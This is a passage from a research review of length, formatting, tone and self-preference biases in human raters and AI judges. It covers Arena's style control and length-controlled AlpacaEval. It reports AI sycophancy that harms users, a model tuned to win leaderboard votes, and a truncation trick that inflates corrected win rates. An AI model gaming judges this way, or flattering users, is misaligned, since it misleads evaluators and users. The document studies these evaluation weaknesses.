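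| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that much of this preference for agreeable answers is reasonable, because it is often strongest where the user is right. The Chatbot Arena results fit this argument less well. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.2 percentage points. When they made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the margin was 23.4 points. For such claims, the margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Arena's voters were often judging answers about their own lives, which may explain why they were keener to hear that they were right.

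Experiments support that explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read about a conflict in which most observers thought the user was in the wrong, and saw a response that either took the user's side or didn't. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality.

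The people who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot were also 25% more convinced they were right afterwards, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A high rating given straight after the conversation doesn't measure that harm.

Agreement seems to please people up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary version. The ordinary version may already have been about as agreeable as they wanted.

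Friendliness is different from agreement. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how helpful people considered them or how much people liked them.

### Good reasons to choose the longer answer

Sometimes the shorter answer leaves out something the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had been told a user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its typical answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut its typical answer from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96% to 89%. A rater who chose the longer version would often have been right, even if they chose it only because it looked thorough.

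Both models cut optional points more heavily than critical ones, so much of the extra length was unnecessary. Gemini's long answers were more than five times the length of its short ones.

A confident tone can also be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of an explanation to the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Penalising every confident answer would be a mistake, because confidence is informative if the model expresses it only when it has good grounds.

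People also want different amounts of detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for brevity more often in other conversations gave less credit for length in their ratings. This suggests that part of the preference for length is a stable taste that people can describe, not just a mistake they make while voting.

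Whether a longer answer helps also depends on the situation. In one study reviewed in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision if they were dining with friends, but not if they were alone. In another, beginners choosing a laptop felt they learned more when a chatbot explained each technical term in a sentence. An expert might have found these explanations tedious.

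### When people prefer the shorter answer

People don't always favour longer answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of detailed answers to questions, includes 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with the human verdict. In 248 of them, people chose the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

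Some evidence suggests that long answers can also serve people badly. In an experiment in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people were best at catching an AI's faulty reasoning when its explanation was of medium length. Shorter explanations may give readers too little to check, and longer ones may make the error harder to find. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words from the tutor was associated with about 20% lower odds that a confused student showed understanding afterwards. But the tutor may have written more for students with harder problems, so length may not have been the cause.

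We can't tell from these studies how large the bias is with current models. Most of the experiments that varied length or tone used models from 2024 or earlier, whose errors may have been easier to spot, and most of the newer evidence on length comes from answers that also differed in other ways. A better test would vary only the length of current models' answers and ask the users who made the requests to choose between them.

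### Does expertise protect against the bias?

Expertise seems to help people notice errors, but there is little sign that it removes their preference for longer answers. In Wu and Aji's study, major factual errors lowered an answer's score by 270 points with the experts and 66 with the crowd workers, while halving its length lowered the score by about the same amount in both groups.

Wu and Aji say that the experts showed the least length bias of all their judges, but the ratings don't clearly support this. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, crowd workers rated the long version 93 points above the short one, and experts rated it 154 points above. The crowd workers were less consistent, which pulls all their ratings closer together, and the experts' ratings come from only 200 comparisons. The larger gap among experts may therefore not mean that they were more biased, but it would be risky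 to assume that they were less biased.

Length may also sway specialists judging work in their own field, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the better document less often when the weaker one was longer. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study usually voted for the answer they considered more accurate, but they could do that only if they noticed the errors. A pharmacist would probably spot the warning missing from the apixaban dosing schedule at once, but might still choose the answer with more headings when comparing two safe ones.

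## Do AI judges share these preferences?

An AI judge can also favour an answer for being longer or neater, even though it processes every word of both answers and so can't skim them as human raters often do. Some of the first AI judges preferred answers that merely repeated themselves.

### Early tests

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judges prefer answers padded with repetition. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two.

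GPT-4 still tended to prefer longer answers in ordinary comparisons, where the extra text wasn't just repetition. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did.

### Length or information?

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) offer an account that fits both results. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

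quality ∝ desirability + information mass

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and a civil tone, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader couldn't have predicted from the request.

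Suppose a model answers the butter question by writing "About 227 grams" three times. The answer is longer but has almost no extra information mass. A conversion table for sticks and cups would add some. If the account is right, an AI judge should ignore or penalize the repetition but may reward the table.

To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 requests normally and then again under various instructions. GPT-4 also judged each new answer against the normal one, so a win rate of 50% would mean the instruction made no difference.

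The researchers first changed desirability while keeping information mass as constant as they could. Pasting the same answer three times brought its win rate below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be biased, contradictory, illogical or offensive did much worse, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Instructions to be logical raised the win rate.

They then changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers had the highest win rate and the concise ones the lowest. Finally, a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own normal answers to 70.2%, and raised GPT-3.5's average win rate on six datasets from 13.9% to 37.4%. A developer could therefore greatly increase a model's win rate with an AI judge by changing a few lines of instructions, without improving the underlying model.

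These experiments make it unlikely that GPT-4 was rewarding length alone. But Hu and colleagues' theory is hard to disprove, because they define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts an answer. If information mass doesn't explain a change in win rate, they can attribute the change to desirability.

Information mass also includes information that isn't useful. For example, a paragraph on French cuisine would add plenty of information mass to an answer about the capital of France. We therefore can't use the account to tell whether a particular verdict was biased.

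### Five judges from 2025

Soumik (2026) tested length and formatting separately in *Judging the Judges*. The study ran from April to June 2025 and used five AI judges and 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions.

For the formatting test, a language model presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, a way of marking headings, bullet points and bold text. For the length test, it elaborated on a short answer without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie in both tests.

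Soumik scored the judges as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did, but on a scale from −1 to +1. A positive score means the judge favoured the answer that used markdown or was longer.

A third test checked whether judges could recognise useful extra text. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and counted how often each judge preferred the complete version.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length | Chose the complete answer |
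|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Four of the five judges clearly favoured markdown. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs to find out whether readers shared this preference, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, while the other four judges ranged from 73% for Llama to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

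Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only about half the pairs. Soumik estimates that the true human figure could be as high as 70%. That would still be far from Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure, but almost the same as Llama's.

The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for maths, but their scores fell to +0.25 and 0 for creative writing. This is partly sensible, because a numbered list can make a calculation easier to follow and headings rarely improve a story. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage on technical questions. With only ten questions per subject, the exact figures are uncertain.

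An AI judge that receives only text also can't see how markdown will look to the user. It gets asterisks and other symbols, and may be unable to tell whether the user's screen will turn them into formatted text.

The judges differed more on length. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, but GPT-4o and Claude had no clear preference. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance.

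One of the four main claims in Soumik's paper is that all the judges preferred concise answers, but in its own table, three of the five preferred longer ones. The claim seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that assumed the longer answer was always in the same position. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was supposed to be longer was shorter. Soumik corrected the scores for this, but those pairs still don't compare a short answer with a padded version of it.

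The truncation test was easier, since an answer with its last 60% missing is usually poor. A judge that favoured longer answers would also have done well on it. The result is most informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which didn't favour padding in the length test. Their choice of the complete answers therefore suggests that they were responding to the content.

### Does a better prompt help?

Soumik also tried several ways to make the judges more accurate. The judge could score both answers on five criteria, reason step by step before choosing, or judge the pair twice, once in each order. If the two orders gave different winners, the result was a tie. Another method combined all three.

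The table shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and its accuracy on about 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is often more attractive. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | With reasoning | Combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | With reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
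| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

The combined method helped three judges on MT-Bench, and the gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are unlikely to be due to chance. With this method, Flash reached the highest agreement in the study for about a tenth of a cent per comparison, roughly a fifteenth of what Claude cost. But on LLMBar, the same method made three judges considerably worse.

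Ties explain much of the contrast. People called a tie in 97 of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons, but Flash with the plain prompt did so in only 17, so the two had to disagree at least 80 times. Judging in both orders produces more ties, which gives a judge like Flash more chances to match people's verdicts. LLMBar has a correct winner for every pair, so each extra tie is a mistake.

Claude's improvement must have a different cause. It already called ties about as often as people did, and the combined method halved the number.

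Having judges reason before giving a verdict was the safest change, because it didn't lower any judge's score on either benchmark. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4 less accurate on LLMBar's difficult pairs, so newer judges may make better use of it.

Reasoning also reduced the preference for markdown in some judges, from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it didn't reduce the preference for length, which went from −0.04 to +0.26 in GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 in Claude. The combined method increased the preference for length in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 50 pairs, any one of these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the methods removed length bias.

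Claude, Llama and Flash agreed with people more often under the combined method, but their preference for longer answers, if anything, increased. This can happen if people are also biased towards longer answers, because an AI judge can then match their verdicts better by becoming more biased. Agreement with human votes is therefore a poor way to check whether a correction for length has worked.

### When the judge is sure and readers are split

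*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) found a much larger gap between an AI judge and people. The study compared short stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models that lack this training. It used 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and both stories in a pair were written from the same premise.

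Seven students of English or psychology chose the story they preferred in each pair without knowing which model had written it. The AI judge scored every story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. The researchers counted the story with the higher average as the judge's choice.

| Reasoning model and its opponent | Students' votes for the reasoning model | AI judge's choices for the reasoning model |
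|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (default effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The students' overall percentage is a share of individual votes, whereas the judge's is a share of pairs. If each student independently had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story, a majority of the seven would choose it in about 61% of pairs, still far below the judge's 98.3%.

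The judge's preference was also less extreme than its win rate suggests. It scored the reasoning models' stories higher by 0.41 points on average, and by only 0.21 in the DeepSeek comparison. Even a small advantage produces a high win rate if the judge gives it to the same model almost every time.

We can't say the judge was wrong about particular stories, because the students barely agreed among themselves. Any two of them preferred the same story in only 52% of pairs, and chance would give 50%. One student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 37%. The reasoning model's 59 wins out of 60 aren't evidence that most readers would prefer its stories.

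Length bias doesn't explain the result, because the judge tended to score longer stories slightly lower on most of the qualities. It scored stories with shorter sentences higher, which may have helped GPT-5, whose sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the judge also chose DeepSeek's R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, even though their sentences were about the same length and R1's stories were 95 words longer, so it must have been responding to something else as well.

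The researchers built the judge from several set-ups of Llama and Qwen models, which they chose because their scores correlated fairly well (0.644) with people's ratings of 97 older stories. Those stories came from people and from AI models of very different abilities, so the differences in quality were easier to see. A judge that can tell a good story from a bad one may still be unreliable when both are good.

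### Do judges favour their own answers?

An AI judge may also show self-preference, which means favouring its own answers more than their quality warrants. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68% as judge.

A gap like this may have causes other than the judge recognising its own writing. The judge may have detected an error in the other answer that people missed. It may also favour a certain style, such as heavy markdown, in any answer, and write in that style itself.

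Models seem to favour their own text partly because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of people and other models with some accuracy. When the researchers trained models further, the ones that became better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly.

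Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to hide the authorship of each answer from the judge in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but self-preference returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. The judge may then have been responding to the content, since a model is likely to agree with an argument it would have made.

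#### Sometimes the judge's own answer is better

If a model solves a maths problem correctly and its opponent doesn't, it should prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined tasks with checkable answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* and found that much of the apparent self-preference reflected better answers. Some was harmful, because judges also tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong.

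Even that harmful part may not be favouritism, because a judge that misunderstands a problem may prefer the same wrong answer when another model gives it. To tell favouritism from misunderstanding, we would need to compare how the judge treats its own mistakes with how it treats similar mistakes by other models. The harm to someone relying on the verdict is the same either way. Using a judge that can't solve the problem is risky, especially if its own answer is in the comparison.

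#### A study of 20 models

Most requests have no single correct answer to check against. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with this by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two other AI models scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good.

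Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons between two other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers least, choosing them 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

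Some of these scores mean little because the models were poor judges. Seven of the 20 chose the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the gap in quality was large, and four of those did little better than guessing. The other 13 were competent judges, but most were not neutral. Six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and three favoured neither by that much.

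Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. For the baseline, they pick one of the two answers as a target and count how often the judge chooses it. Either answer can be the target, so the baseline can't average more than 50%, whatever style the judge likes.

A judge that always chose the longer answer and always wrote the longest answers itself would choose its own answer 100% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its self-preference score would be 50 points, even though authorship had no effect on its choices. A judge that preferred long answers but wrote short ones would appear to prefer other models. A better baseline would be how often other judges choose LongCat's answers over the same opponents.

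The quality scores are another weak point because they come from AI judges with preferences of their own. To check them, three human experts grouped answers by quality, concentrating on close cases. In 79.8% of pairs, their groupings matched the AI judges' decisions about which answers were equally good. That is reasonable for close cases, but it leaves about a fifth of the pairs in dispute. The paper's two sets of results by type of task also contradict each other, so we shouldn't rely on either.

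Yang and colleagues tested a remedy on four models that favoured their own answers. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three must have improved much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

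#### Favouring relatives

A judge may also favour models from the company that built it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) re-analysed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench and found that GPT-4 favoured other OpenAI models, as well as longer answers. Excluding the judge from the models being compared may therefore not be enough to avoid bias. As with self-preference, though, the judge may simply favour a style that the company's models share.

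### Have newer judges improved?

Blatant repetition misled GPT-3.5 but rarely GPT-4, so that weakness had already begun to shrink in 2023. Position bias may also have shrunk, since Soumik's five judges showed almost none when both answers were identical. But *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), which tested judges in several languages, found that they still favoured the first answer on average, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also found position bias.

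Some AI judges still favour longer answers more than human raters do. PRIMEAPE measured this difference for each judge. GPT-4o-mini was 11.3 points above the human level and Llama 3.3 70B was 9.9 points above it, while the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini were about 2 points below. The average was 4.7 points, and it rose to 6.5 after the researchers excluded three judges whose verdicts had low validity. A low length bias may therefore sometimes mean that a judge is judging poorly.

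PRIMEAPE also looked at pairs that people had rated as equal but on which an AI judge chose a winner. The judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If length had made no difference, the figure should have been close to 50%, unless the longer answers had small advantages that the raters overlooked.

Formatting also still affects AI judges' verdicts. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. When the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases. In separate tests, GPT-4o reversed 36.6% of its verdicts when the researchers changed an answer's length.

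Averaged across judges, the list format reversed 28.6% of verdicts, a professional tone 15.4%, and technical jargon 8.3%. To interpret these figures, we would need to know how often the judges change their verdicts when they see the same pair twice. A "comprehensive" list may also contain more than the original did, so some of the reversals could be justified.

More capable AI judges aren't necessarily less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

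Most of these studies, including those published in late 2026, tested models from 2024 or 2025, so they give little direct evidence about the newest judges. In Soumik's study, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both favoured markdown, but only Llama clearly favoured length. Before relying on a judge's verdicts, it is therefore safer to test it with the intended prompt than to assume it shares other models' biases. Soumik has released the study's 375 test pairs for this purpose, although they are too few to detect a small bias.

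## Can a ranking be corrected for length and style?

The people who run a leaderboard can estimate how much length and formatting help answers across all the votes, then subtract that effect from the models' scores. Arena calls this style control. It doesn't require finding the individual votes that a long or neatly formatted answer won unfairly, which nobody could do across millions of votes.

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The group wanted to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

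### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the gap between two models' scores. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × header difference + c₃ × list difference + c₄ × bold difference)

The calculation has four steps:

1. For every vote, count the tokens (words or parts of words), headers, lists and bold passages in each answer.
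2. Turn each pair of counts into a difference.
3. Find the model scores and the four coefficients, c₁ to c₄, that together best predict the votes.
4. Rank the models by their scores alone.

Leaving out the style terms in the last step is the same as setting every style difference to zero. The adjusted scores therefore estimate which answer would win if both were equally long and equally formatted.

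The regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because the difference in length varies between comparisons. Suppose model A usually writes 100 tokens more than model B, but sometimes writes 300 more and sometimes writes less. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the length coefficient goes up. If A wins just as often regardless of length, the coefficient stays near zero and A's wins count toward its estimated strength. The regression estimates a single length coefficient from all pairs of models.

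LMSYS measures the difference in length relative to the total:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20-token difference counts 17 times as much for the shorter pair, which makes sense because one answer is twice as long as the other. The formula works less well for headers. As written, it gives 1 whenever only one answer has headers, whether that answer has one header or twenty.

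### From a coefficient to a win probability

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's team published newer coefficients in a post titled *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). The coefficient for length was 0.2381, but we can't interpret it without knowing the scale of the length difference, and LMSYS doesn't explain how it "normalizes" the ratio above.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Arena's method to an experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chat model and people voted on the results. They standardized each ratio over all the comparisons, so a value of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. They then multiplied that value by the coefficient and put the result directly into the sigmoid.

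If two models are otherwise evenly matched, an answer that is one standard deviation longer therefore wins with probability sigmoid(0.2381), or 55.9%. The table gives the same calculation for each feature, along with its value on Arena's usual scale, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win probability with one standard deviation more | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
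| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% | 41 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% | 5 |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% | 3 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% | 2 |

We would also need the standard deviation of the ratio in Arena's data to calculate how much 20 extra tokens change an answer's chance of winning. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, the 40-token answer would beat the 20-token one 56.6% of the time, and the 520-token answer would beat the 500-token one 50.4% of the time.

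Formatting may influence voters even though its coefficients are small. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression divides the credit between length and formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 analysis, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056.

The coefficients also differ between leaderboards. In the first round of voting in Huang and colleagues' experiment, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second round, length had a coefficient of 0.39 and bold text had a coefficient of about zero. Each round had only about a thousand votes or fewer, so some of this is noise, but applying one site's coefficients to another site's votes would be risky.

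### How far did models move?

The table shows how some models' ranks changed in 2024 when LMSYS adjusted for length, for formatting, and for both. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
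| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The results supported the suspicion that presentation accounted for part of GPT-4o mini's rank. On a set of harder requests, the correction moved it from 4th to 11th and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for first. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it rose only from 4th to 3rd on the harder requests, and its overall rank didn't change.

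Adjusting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length did, even though length has a much larger coefficient. The size of an adjustment also depends on how unusual a model's answers are in that respect, and Claude 3 Opus probably used little formatting. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients also include some of the effect of length.

Correcting for length and style has changed some later leaderboards much more than others. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares code completions, adjusted for length and waiting time and found that its tiers of models barely changed. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), adjusting for length alone was enough to move Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th.

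The largest shifts come from Compar:IA, the French voting site that *What Wins a Vote?* studies. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Small changes in score can cause such large jumps in rank if many models have similar scores. In the study's data, adjusting for formatting hardly changed the overall pattern of scores (the correlation between old and new scores was 0.985), but Mistral Small still fell 24 places.

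### A model tuned to win votes

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The model that people could download was a different one. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

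The site also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoji. Style control lowered it from 2nd to 5th. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the released version had no such tuning.

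Style control moved the tuned model down three places, but the released version ranked another 27 places lower. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were close, so the number of places exaggerates the difference. Still, the adjustment probably missed much of what the tuning had added. Some of that may have been real improvement, since a model tuned on people's preferences may learn to give more useful answers, but some may also have been style that the four features don't measure, such as a warmer tone.

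*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that when a field relies too heavily on one leaderboard, developers may tune their models to do well on it without making real progress. Style control makes it harder to do this through long answers and headings, but not through other ways of pleasing voters.

### Adjusting for tone

Chen and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression to try to cover some of what was missing. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these additions, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

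Emoji had a coefficient of −0.0039, so they don't seem to have won votes by themselves. The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone, −0.0258 for a neutral one and −0.0428 for a negative one. These are small next to the coefficient for length.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat the others, without adjusting for anything else. The table shows how often replies with the tone on the left beat replies with the tone at the top.

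| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Cheerful replies did best overall, perhaps partly because better models are also more cheerful. Surprisingly, very negative replies beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for harsh replies, with requests such as "Roast me". These users will be disappointed by mild criticism, and even more by a polite refusal.

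The classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages, so it couldn't take into account what the user had asked for. In the regression, very negative replies had a coefficient close to zero (−0.0034), perhaps because some users had asked for insults and others hadn't. Length has the same problem, since a single coefficient covers both users who want detail and users who want one line.

### Is style control now the default?

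Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, so a recent score quoted from the main text leaderboard is probably an adjusted one. Compar:IA also turns style control on by default.

Arena has made at least one exception. In August 2025, it announced that its leaderboard for models with web search would show unadjusted scores by default, because style had different effects there and needed further study.

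The same technique can correct for other influences on votes. In May 2026, Arena found that when it inserted a comparison into an existing chat, users favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a term to the regression to correct for this. The site also published the code behind its rankings when it was called LMArena, so other researchers can calculate scores with and without an adjustment.

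### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A few months before LMSYS introduced style control, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar correction for an AI judge. AlpacaEval was a popular test in which models answered 805 requests and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from a fixed opponent, also GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fitted this formula:

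P(model beats opponent) = sigmoid(model term + length term + request term)

The model term is the model's overall strength compared with the opponent. The request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, which reflects an assumption that extra length matters less and less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995.

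To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the requests. Unlike Arena, they gave each model its own length coefficient. They also adjusted only for length, whereas Arena adjusts for formatting too.

They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers.

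| Model and win rate | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail could raise its score by 14 points before the correction, but by less than 2 afterwards. Being concise still lowered its score by 8 points, which may be fair if the shorter answers left out something useful.

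The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Even if it is real, it shows only that the corrected AI judge agreed more closely with human voters, who may favour length themselves.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the length correction. They took a set of GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The true win rate was 3.7%, because almost every answer was now useless. But the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate.

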